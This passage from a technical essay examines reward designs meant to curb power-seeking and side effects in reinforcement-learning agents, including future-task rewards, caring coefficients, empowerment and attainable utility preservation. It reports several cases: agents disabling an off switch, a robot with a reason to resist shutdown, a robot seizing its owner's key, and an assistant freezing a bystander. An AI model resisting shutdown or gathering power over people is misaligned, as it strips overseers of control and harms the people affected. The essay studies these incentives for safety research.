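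Making all the rewards negative wouldn't help. If the designer subtracts 100 from each, the agent loses 95 points per step if it stays on the stepping stone and about 99 if it keeps moving, so it still stays.

The paper's main theorem covers any score that mixes a state's true reward with its *value*, a measure of how good the future looks from that state. Let $r$ be the true reward, $V_*$ the value under the best policy and $\hat r$ the designer's score. The score conflates the two to degree β if, for some positive $c$ and some constant $k$,

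$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*.$$

By the theorem, for any fixed degree of conflation β above zero, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for β = 0.1 means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of about 0.02 is enough under the exact condition. The stepping stone's value is about 97 points higher than the common state's, so even a small fraction of that difference outweighs the loss from standing there.

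### How such rewards arise

In some tasks, a designer can reward only the goal and none of the means to it. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where a score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position is enough. A player protects its queen because the queen helps it win. If the score also gave points for finishing the game with a queen, the player might refuse to sacrifice its queen even when doing so would win the game.

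In other tasks, designers reward intermediate steps because a score that is zero nearly everywhere makes learning slow. The same kind of reward can come from human feedback. In a common method, people choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm infers rewards from their choices by assuming that they compare the total reward in each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. They prefer a clip in which a robot moves towards a treasure to one in which it moves away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither.

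Marklund and his co-authors model people who judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. Given unlimited comparisons of single steps that together link all the states, the standard method learns the value, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In the three-state environment, the resulting agent averages −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01.

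They connect this to an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to play Montezuma's Revenge from a reward learned from human feedback. The agent climbed a ladder that players have to use to get the key, and stayed at the top. They also describe a hypothetical agent that people want to shut down. If it earns a small reward for each step it spends nearly shut down, it may earn the most by staying that way and never shutting down completely.

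The paper traces the problem to two features these cases share. The agent can't visit the high-reward states often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state that has high value but a low reward. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and the paper acknowledges that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit its definition of conflation exactly.

### From an endless task to a last step

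Most of this failure disappears if the agent has a fixed number of steps and is scored only on its last state. Suppose again that M = 100 and the stepping stone earns a credit of 5. An agent on the stepping stone with 20 steps left can wait there until the last step, then move to the goal and score 100. The credit makes no difference, because the agent can't collect it repeatedly. It matters only when the goal is out of reach. For example, an agent still in the common state with one step left would do best, by the true rewards, to stay there, but with the credit it tries for the stepping stone.

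A deadline also limits the harm when every step counts toward the score. The agent spends 19 steps collecting 5 points each before moving to the goal, and its true total is 100 − 19 = 81. Going straight to the goal and then staying in the common state would have earned 100, so the agent loses 19 points, whereas in the endless task it never reaches the goal. This assumes that the agent knows how many steps it has left.

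The preference for keeping a resource rather than using it does carry over. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% charge, each cup it delivers uses 10 percentage points, and the designer rewards remaining charge because tomorrow's tasks will need it. Each delivered cup earns 0.5 points. If each percentage point of charge left at the end earns 0.04, the robot gives up 0.4 by delivering a cup, so it delivers all five. At 0.06, it gives up 0.6 per cup, so it does best to deliver none and keep its charge. The agent therefore keeps the resource only if the reward for it exceeds what using it would earn, whereas in the endless example a reward about 1% as large as the goal's was enough.

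A designer can accidentally create such a reward with reward-shaping bonuses. Suppose the potential is 2 for each key and 5 for each sword. The player gains 2 points when it picks up a key and loses them when it uses the key. If the player starts with nothing and rewards aren't discounted, these bonuses add up to the inventory score from the start of this section. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method normally takes back each bonus at the next step, but it can't take back the final one because the episode has ended.

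The standard remedy is to set the potential of the last state to zero, so a player holding a key and a sword gives back their 7 points when the episode ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general requirement that any shaping reward left at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. It also shows that an agent can't raise its return by going round in circles to collect these bonuses. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately gives last states nonzero potentials, giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in exchange for faster learning.

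A designer can also confuse means with ends when choosing a terminal penalty. Knowing that visitors sometimes break the vase, the designer might deduct 5 points for each visitor in the flat at the end of the episode. Even if the robot puts the vase on a high shelf where nobody can knock it over, it still loses points for each visitor who stays, so it has a reason to make them leave.

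## When the agent is rewarded for what remains possible afterwards

A designer who doesn't know which objects will matter later could score the robot on what it would still be able to do. The designer then doesn't have to list breaking the vase as damage, because a robot that has broken it can't put flowers in it, which lowers its score. Krakovna and colleagues build such a score, the *future-task reward*. Its simplest form comes close to rewarding power directly. A second version gives no credit for extra ability and is equivalent to a penalty.

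### Drawing tomorrow's task

The calculation has four steps. The new task in it is hypothetical.

1. The current task stops in some state $s_T$.
2. The method draws a new task $i$ from a distribution $F$. The task is to reach a goal state, which is worth 1 point, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.
3. The method estimates how well an agent that pursued this task perfectly would do from $s_T$. A goal $N_i$ steps away has a value of $\gamma^{N_i}$, which is close to 1 for a nearby goal and 0 for one that is out of reach.
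4. The agent earns the average of these values, multiplied by a weight β.

As a formula, this is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=D(s)\,\beta\sum_i V_i^*(s)\,F(i),\qquad V_i^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

The factor $D$ is 1 in an end state and $1-\gamma$ everywhere else. Krakovna and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the chance that the current task continues for another step, so $1-\gamma$ is the chance that it stops and the new task begins. If $\gamma$ is 1, the agent receives the future-task reward only when the episode ends, which makes it a terminal reward.

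An older method rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state, which is the same formula with only one possible future task. This method fails when the current task requires something irreversible. An agent that has to break an egg to make an omelette loses that whole reward when it breaks the egg, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. With many possible future tasks, setting the fire reduces the reward far more than breaking the egg does.

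Giving every goal state the same weight has odd effects, though. Suppose the flat contains a vase, whole or broken, and a radio that is either broken or tuned to one of 99 stations, which makes 200 possible states. Breaking the vase puts half of them out of reach, but breaking the radio puts 99% out of reach, however little the owner values the radio. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that future work could learn the distribution of tasks from human feedback.

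### Two states and a study key

The plain future-task reward averages the best the agent could do on each of many possible goals. Turner and colleagues' measure of power is also an average of optimal values, so, apart from scaling and other details, the future-task reward is a reward for having power.

An example with two states shows what follows. The agent starts in $x_0$. Action $a$ takes it to $x_1$, from which it can't return, and action $b$ keeps it where it is. By default it takes $a$. From $x_0$ it could still do either future task, with values of 1 for reaching $x_0$ and γ for reaching $x_1$. From $x_1$ the values are 0 and 1. With no task reward, the discounted totals are:

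- **Following the default:** $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)+\gamma\beta F(1)$
- **Staying in $x_0$:** $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)+\gamma\beta\,(F(0)+\gamma F(1))$

Staying earns more than following the default whenever $F(0)>(1-\gamma)F(1)$. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and equally likely tasks, staying earns 0.95 and following the default earns 0.545, so the agent has an interference incentive. Following the default would earn more only if the second task were more than ten times as likely as the first.

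In the flat, the same incentive can bring the robot into conflict with its owner. Suppose ten tasks are equally likely tomorrow, and each adds 1 point to the terminal reward if the robot can still do it, however long it takes. A robot that has stood idle all evening could do six of them, including the flowers. It can never do the tenth. The other three are in the study, but the owner will leave at step 15 with the only study key. If the robot takes the key first, it can do nine tasks instead of six, so taking the key adds 3 points to the terminal reward.

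Carrying the key would be worth much less to the agent if the key always hung on its hook. The best plan for a task in the study already includes fetching it, so carrying it would only save time. With γ = 0.99, cutting a task from 12 steps to 4 raises its value from 0.89 to 0.96. The agent gains more by securing opportunities that would otherwise disappear, often because somebody else is about to use them up or take them away.

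### Rewarding only what was possible anyway

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, for as many steps as the real agent has acted. Both agents then pursue the same future task, the real one from $s_T$ and the reference agent from its own state $s'_T$. Whichever arrives first waits, and the real agent gets the point only after both have reached the goal.

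The slower agent therefore sets the value. If nothing happens by chance, and $V$ and $V'$ are the values for the real agent and the reference agent, the combined value is

$$\gamma^{\max(N,N')}=\min(V,V').$$

The real agent gains nothing by being faster than the reference agent, or by being able to do a task that the reference agent can't. This cap can also be written as a penalty:

1. If $V$ is at least $V'$, then $\min(V,V')=V'$, and the shortfall $\max(0,V'-V)$ is 0.
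2. If $V$ is below $V'$, then $\min(V,V')=V$, which is $V'$ minus the shortfall $V'-V$.
3. In both cases, $\min(V,V')=V'-\max(0,V'-V)$.

Averaging over the future tasks gives

$$\beta\sum_i F(i)\min(V_i,V'_i)=\beta\sum_i F(i)V'_i-\beta\sum_i F(i)\max(0,V'_i-V_i).$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the baseline. In an episode of fixed length, the agent can't change it, so it can't affect the agent's choices. The second sum is a penalty for lost ability. Krakovna and colleagues note that it produces the same incentives as relative reachability, the measure from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

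The evening with the study key shows the equivalence:

| How the evening ends | Plain reward | Plain reward minus 10 | Capped reward | Penalty for lost tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole, owner has the key | 6 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Vase broken, owner has the key | 5 | −5 | 5 | −1 |
| Vase whole, robot has the key | 9 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| Vase broken, robot has the key | 8 | −2 | 5 | −1 |

Whether the reward is positive or negative doesn't affect the agent's incentive to gain power. Subtracting 10 makes every score negative, but taking the key still raises the score by 3 points. The capped reward is never negative, yet it removes the incentive because taking the key no longer raises the score.

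The cap has to apply to each task separately. If the designer capped only the total at 6, a robot that broke the vase and took the key would score 6, as if it had done no damage. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalising falls in *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of how far an agent's actions control its future state. An agent that loses access to one state and gains access to another can keep the same empowerment, and would then not be penalised for the loss.

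### What the proposition guarantees

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the capped version creates no interference incentive in a deterministic environment. With $W$ again the total added reward in the absence of a task reward, and π′ the baseline policy, their Proposition 2 states that for every policy π,

$$W_\pi(s_0)\le W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

The result holds because the slower of the two agents can't be faster than the reference agent. No policy can therefore earn more than the reference agent would earn alone, and the baseline policy earns exactly that much. The result doesn't extend to environments with chance events, because the two agents may encounter different ones.

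It also doesn't cover an agent that is busy with a task. Suppose the owner would have left an idle robot switched on, but decides to switch this one off for good after seeing it head for the tomato seedlings. By default the robot could have done six tasks tomorrow. After a shutdown it can do none, so it loses 6 points under the capped reward and has a reason to resist. The cap stops the robot from earning extra reward by gaining abilities, but the robot still has a reason to defend those it would have had by default.

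### Five small environments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on agents in five grid worlds. One is the sushi restaurant, where interference means taking the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. In the other four, the agent can cause side effects:

- **Vase:** a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. Nothing else threatens it, unlike the vase on the conveyor belt in the earlier experiments.
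- **Box:** a box blocks the way. The quickest route pushes it into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one pushes it aside.
- **Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3:** the agent collects two or three coins from among as many boxes, and can save time by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

The agents learned by trial and error. Some calculated the future-task values exactly, and others used a small neural network to estimate the value of any goal from any state. The figures are averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, from 10 random seeds for the agents with exact values and 50 for those with the network.

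| Added reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Soko-coin-2: side effects | Soko-coin-3: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
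| Future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. The reward for being able to return to the start protected the vase but not the boxes, because the agent can't complete the box tasks without doing something irreversible. The network prevented side effects less reliably. In Soko-coin-3, its agents still caused about a third as many as an agent with no added reward.

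The experimenters tried eight values of β and used the highest that still let the exact agents earn the full task reward, or the network agents at least 90% of it. A designer outside a laboratory could choose β this way, but could not use the method from the earlier relative-reachability experiments.

There is less evidence for the cap, because the baseline made a difference only in the sushi environment. In the other four, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The agent could therefore have reached from the start any state it can reach later, so the cap has almost nothing to remove. These tests show that the future-task reward can prevent several kinds of damage, but only one test gives the agent a chance to gain options at somebody else's expense.

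### Scoring what other people can do

Even with the cap, the score concerns the robot's own abilities. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, replace them with the prospects of whoever uses the environment next. Their agent finishes its episode before anybody else acts. At the end it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward for its last step, $s'$ is the end state, and each $V$ is a possible *value function*, which gives the return that future users can expect from a given state. $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's expected returns count. If γ is 1 and the value functions are the agent's own for reaching various goals, the formula reduces to the plain future-task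 reward.

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two in a simulated kitchen where an agent loses a point for every action. Each pair below gives the number of extra steps the acting agent took, then the number the next agent needed. An infinity sign means the next agent couldn't do its task.

| Situation | No added reward | Agent's own future ability | Next agent's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, ∞ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
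| Peanut | 0, ∞ | 1, ∞ | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, closing the fridge saves the food for everyone, so it doesn't matter whose future ability is counted. In the peanut case, the next agent has an allergy and the acting agent does not. An agent that considers only its own future wipes down the kitchen, which takes one step, instead of disinfecting it, which takes two. In the salt case, a tall agent that expects to be the next user may put the shaker on the top shelf, where a shorter agent needs an extra step to get it. In the cookies case, the agent turns on the oven for the next user.

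In another experiment, six agents want to play with a doll one after another, each entering at a different point. With no added reward, the first agent leaves with the doll. If the reward counts the first agent's own future ability, it leaves the doll at its own entrance. If the reward counts everyone's prospects, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. In these examples, the change redirects the incentive from the agent's power to other people's. The examples are easier than most real cases because the acting agent knew what the next user would want or had only a few possibilities to consider. Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent with inaccurate value functions may fail to accommodate people or may harm them.

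How much the agent does for others depends on the caring coefficient. In an earlier version of the paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had two agents share a workshop with one key. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but spares the second a loss of 90, so it returns the key if the coefficient exceeds 1/90. If the coefficient exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which means the first loses 8 points and the second gains 8. In a variant where the agents took turns, the first agent carried extra materials for the second if the coefficient was large enough, although this lowered their average reward.

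### Control on somebody else's behalf

An agent can increase one person's prospects by restricting another's. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to agent 2, who loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If agent 1 gives agent 2's losses the same weight as its own, it walks around the garden. If it gives them ten times the weight, it spends 50 points to build a fence, and agent 3 then has to take the long way too. The fence works like the lock that kept visitors away from the vase, but it protects a person's interests.

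The paper also has a capped version, which replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent loses points for leaving others worse off than they were at the start and gains nothing for leaving them better off. In the doll example, the capped agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would put agent 6 at a disadvantage. A cap like this should also remove the reason for the fence, since agent 3 was going to cross the garden anyway. But if a single value function covers everything a person cares about, the agent can still harm that person in one respect and make up for it in another.

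Capping the term also removes the incentive to help. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, using a grid where a person is trapped in a vat that stands in the agent's way. An agent with only a task reward smashed the vat as a shortcut, which freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With a penalty for negative side effects, the agent went around the vat, and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding a reward based on the agent imagining itself in the person's position raised the rescue rate to 99.8%, and the agent still left the vat intact in 99.2% of episodes when nobody was trapped.

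Yang and colleagues show what can happen to people a reward leaves out. They trained one kind of assistant to increase a user's empowerment, measured by how strongly the user's actions affect the state three steps later. The reward applies at every step, not only at the end. In one of their grids, a bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but didn't, because the user never had a goal in that corner.

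Yang and colleagues then let the assistant freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. An assistant that tried to infer and serve the user's current goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for one that maximised the user's empowerment. They think the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, while the second already allowed for them.

Including the bystander in the assistant's reward helps the bystander. In 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, an assistant that gave equal weight to both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the users earned significantly less reward.

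### Combining several people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that measures such as relative reachability record what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, not what people can do. Their alternative starts from the number of goals each person can effectively reach, in bits, and combines people as follows:

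$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

$I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and ξ controls how much extra weight the total gives to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1, the owner can reach sixteen goals (4 bits) and a lodger only four (2 bits). The total is about 1.68. If each can reach eight goals, it rises to 2. If the lodger stays at four goals, the total approaches 2 but never exceeds it, however many goals the owner can reach. The robot therefore gains little by making a powerful person more powerful, although it may still gain by moving some of that person's power to somebody weaker.

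*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that help people write text or code. It trains the assistant to complete only what is predictable, using the longest continuation whose likelihood stays above a threshold. The assistant therefore types the routine parts, and the person still makes the important design decisions.

An objective based on people's power can give a robot a reason to reduce its own options. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design assumes that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. If the robot commits to leaving the study key on the table, the owner can plan on using the study, so the owner's measured power may rise, and the robot's reward with it.

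But Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to give the robot an incentive to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, and they consider this desirable. A robot that can act is more useful to people than one that can't, so its own power is still valuable to it as a means. Whether it would accept being switched off depends on how the objective weighs the owner's power to stop it against everything else it could enable people to do.

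## When changes in the agent's own power are penalised

A designer can also penalise changes in the agent's power directly. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises the agent whenever an action raises or lowers its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* as a way to avoid side effects without listing them. They expect designers to get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. An agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will probably also stay able to do what its designers turn out to want.

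### The penalty, part by part

The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, each a reward function $R_i$ that the agent never actually has to pursue. For each goal, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest discounted total that the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on cared only about that goal. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent's score for a step is

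$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R$ is the task reward. The numerator compares acting with doing nothing for each goal, and the absolute value makes gains and losses count equally. The denominator is the agent's total ability if it does nothing. Dividing by it makes the penalty a proportion, so doubling every auxiliary reward does not change the penalty. The weight λ loosely reflects how much the designer distrusts the task reward.

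Suppose the household robot has three auxiliary goals, and the owner is about to leave with the study key. The robot can take the key, which gives it another option, or break the vase, which removes one. It can also knock the vase over while lunging for the key.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Take the key | Break the vase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
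| Fetch a book from the study | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dock at the charger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Taking the key changes one value by 0.6, so the penalty is 0.6/2 = 0.3, multiplied by λ. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.4λ. The penalty for doing both is 0.7λ, although the total of the values hardly changes. With many random goals, this total behaves much like the formal measure of power, which is an average of optimal values, but AUP also penalises an agent for swapping some abilities for others.

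### Gains, losses or both

The designer could penalise only some of these changes. The figures below are again multiples of λ:

| What costs points | Take the key | Break the vase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Losses only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gains only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Net gain, with a bonus for a net loss | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

A penalty for losses alone resembles the capped future-task reward. It neither encourages nor discourages taking the key, so the key is worth taking if it helps with the cups at all. A penalty for gains alone doesn't protect the vase. The version in the last row drops the absolute value, so it rewards the robot with 0.4λ for breaking the vase. The robot would get the largest possible bonus by switching itself off, which would reduce its total ability from 2 to 0.

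Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli chose the absolute value of the change because a penalty for losses alone lets the agent avoid shutdown without being penalised, as happened with relative reachability. They want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no reason to shut itself down.

They tested this in small grids, in episodes of at most twenty steps, with thirty random auxiliary goals. In the off-switch grid the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and it can't reach its goal in that time. The best outcome there is to fail the task. The other four grids check whether the agent pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumps into a person, puts a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocks a pallet that is on its way to somebody. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, tabulates the results, which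 include these:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Gains and losses, looking one step ahead | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Gains and losses, looking further ahead | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agent in the third row uses the formula above as written, and it still disables the switch. If an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The formula compares these two values, so it measures a change of only 1 point. A comparison with actually being shut down would give 250. The agent in the last row compares acting and then waiting for several steps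 with waiting the whole time, and an agent that only waits is off by the end. This comparison requires a model of the environment, which was perfect in these tests.

AUP also handles the locked door better than a plain penalty for a broken vase. Locking visitors out makes the vase more likely to survive, which raises the value of the flower goal, so AUP penalises it. AUP creates no incentive to interfere, even when chance is involved. An idle agent's penalty is always 0, because the agent is compared with itself. The values are averages over chance, so the designer doesn't need to replay random events such as someone stumbling. However, the robot no longer has a reason to put the vase on a high shelf, since that raises the same value.

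One experiment seems to suggest that the absolute value is unnecessary. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) trained agents with the net version from the last row of the table of penalties, and these agents behaved exactly like agents trained with the absolute value. The thesis repeats the result in Appendix C.

The test is very narrow. It used two grids, the crate and the person, with twenty-step episodes, twenty auxiliary goals and λ fixed at 0.01, and it compared the agents' actions in the ten steps before they would have learned their true goal. Neither grid has an off switch or much for the agent to gain. The result is also odd, because wedging the crate in a corner should lower the agent's average ability, and the net version should penalise that. The appendix reports the match without explaining it. I am not confident that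 the result would carry over to a third grid, let alone to a setting where power is available. The paper calls the choice between these versions "more of an art than a science".

The same paper gives a theoretical reason to treat gains and losses differently. It models an agent that will learn its true goal at some later time, whatever it does in the meantime. Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy until then trades off the reward the agent expects now against its power when it learns the goal. Such an agent should avoid losing power, but the theorem gives it no reason to avoid gaining power. The case for penalising gains rests on a risk the model leaves out. The model assumes that the person always manages to communicate the goal and that the agent always adopts it, but Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might use its power to prevent the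 correction.

### The SafeLife experiments

The early grids had only dozens of states, and *SafeLife 1.0* named AUP among the methods that needed more research before use in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, which builds on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread.

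The agent earned its task reward by creating grey cells in marked areas or by removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of an episode differed from what they would have been without the agent. A perfect score was 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

Random goals over billions of states would take far too long to learn, so the experimenters used a single auxiliary goal:

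1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could get from each situation.
3. The agent trained on its task for another 3.9 million steps with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty. The schedule differed slightly for the two harder grey-cell tasks.

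| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but they vary a lot. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, rather than 28%, with 98% of the reward. The agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on. In two of the four tasks, agents with a cruder penalty for any cell that differed from its starting value caused fewer side effects than AUP agents, but they earned less reward, and usually none when yellow cells appeared at random.

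The score shows that AUP reduced damage, but the experiments are weak evidence about power. There was no one else in these levels for the agent to disempower, and a single auxiliary goal is a poor measure of general ability.

Later work has mostly borrowed the idea. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) discusses AUP as an alternative to SafeLife's measure of side effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limits of AUP: someone has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees how often harm will occur. Their method for language-model agents keeps the comparison with a cautious default but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from separate evaluators, so it need not measure power. According to *Small agents should know what their tools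 do* (2026), research on side effects in language-model agents has mostly concerned evaluation, not training.

### Useful work also changes power

A robot gains abilities when it charges its battery and uses them up when it delivers cups. AUP doesn't distinguish between taking the study key because the owner asked for a book and taking it because it might be useful later.

Part of the reply is that changes the agent can easily undo cost little. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a bound for auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can get from one state to another in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, the best achievable value of any such goal differs between the two states by at most

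$$\frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.996, a change that takes five steps to make and five to undo shifts a value by at most about 5, out of a possible 250. This limit doesn't apply to irreversible changes, so the designer has to rely on λ.

Suppose the robot gets 0.5 points for fetching the book, which requires the key, and breaking the vase saves time worth 0.5 points. The robot spares the vase if 0.4λ exceeds 0.5, so λ must be above 1.25. It still fetches the book if 0.3λ is below 0.5, so λ must be below about 1.67. With any λ between these values, the robot fetches the book and spares the vase. But if the book were worth only 0.3 points, the robot would stop fetching it at λ = 1, which is too low to protect the vase, so no λ would achieve both.

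Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a large penalty weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low. In SafeLife, λ could rise to 0.5 before the agent became noticeably more cautious, and at still higher values the agent stopped moving.

### Whose abilities, and which ones

Random goals might also miss the kinds of power that matter to people. The main reply is that Turner and colleagues found five random goals were enough to protect the crate. If abilities were unrelated to each other, it would take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect it. They infer that an action which ruins one goal tends to ruin many. In SafeLife a single goal worked, but the experimenters were surprised to find that using four or eight gave worse results.

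The 2022 paper tested more directly whether the AUP agent would be better placed than an agent with no penalty to pursue 1,000 randomly drawn "true" goals. It was better placed for 78% of the goals in the crate grid and 49% in the grid with the person. The paper doesn't explain the difference. AUP did far better in both grids for a goal designed to reflect what people wanted there.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP, like the future-task reward, would measure only what the agent can do, even with a perfect sample of goals. If a robot accidentally cancels its owner's train ticket, its own abilities in the flat don't change, so AUP doesn't penalise the damage. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli acknowledge that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary values.

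A designer could choose the goals by hand instead. An agent that has already learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets could use those three goals as its auxiliary set, and would then be careful with vases, floors and equipment. This is easier than listing every way to damage them, but the designer again has to think of everything worth protecting.

A harder problem is that the penalty covers only one agent's measured ability, while its effective control can grow elsewhere, such as through another system that acts on its behalf or people who have come to rely on its advice. To use a broader measure, designers would have to decide which other systems and people count as extensions of the agent, and AUP offers no way to do that. The measurement can also go out of date. In SafeLife, the network that estimated the agent's ability stayed fixed while the agent kept learning.

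### Empowerment as the measure

Some researchers measure power without reference to any goals. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. A robot that can still reach eight end states with five steps left has an empowerment of 3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the size of its option set.

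An early proposal for avoiding side effects was to have the agent minimise its empowerment. Like the net version of AUP, this rewards an agent for making itself helpless, since a robot that can reach only one state has 0 bits of empowerment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that when an idealised agent with unlimited computing power pursues empowerment instead, its behaviour often looks like power-seeking.

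Turner objects in his thesis that the number of steps is arbitrary. In one of the thesis's examples, empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the number grows. Empowerment can also fail to measure control over the route. Suppose a robot passes through one of two rooms and ends up in the kitchen or the study. In one flat the first room determines the final room, and in another the robot can choose both freely. Empowerment is 1 bit after one step and after two in both flats, but only the second flat allows all four combinations. The formal measure of power distinguishes the flats because it counts rewards along the way.

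Neither objection matters much for a terminal term, which has a fixed horizon and does not depend on the route the agent takes. A bigger obstacle is that empowerment is hard to calculate, as Heitzig and Potham note. But it can be applied to people as well as to the agent, as Yang and colleagues did with users and bystanders.

### Scoring only the end state

AUP applies its penalty at every step. A terminal version would depend only on the agent's abilities in the end state, and the designer would have to measure them as if the agent could continue afterwards. Otherwise every ability would be zero once the episode ended. This happened in the early grids, where reaching the goal ended the episode. Finishing the task therefore counted as losing every ability, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished it.

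A terminal penalty can't use the stepwise baseline, so the designer would also have to compare the robot with one that had been idle all evening.

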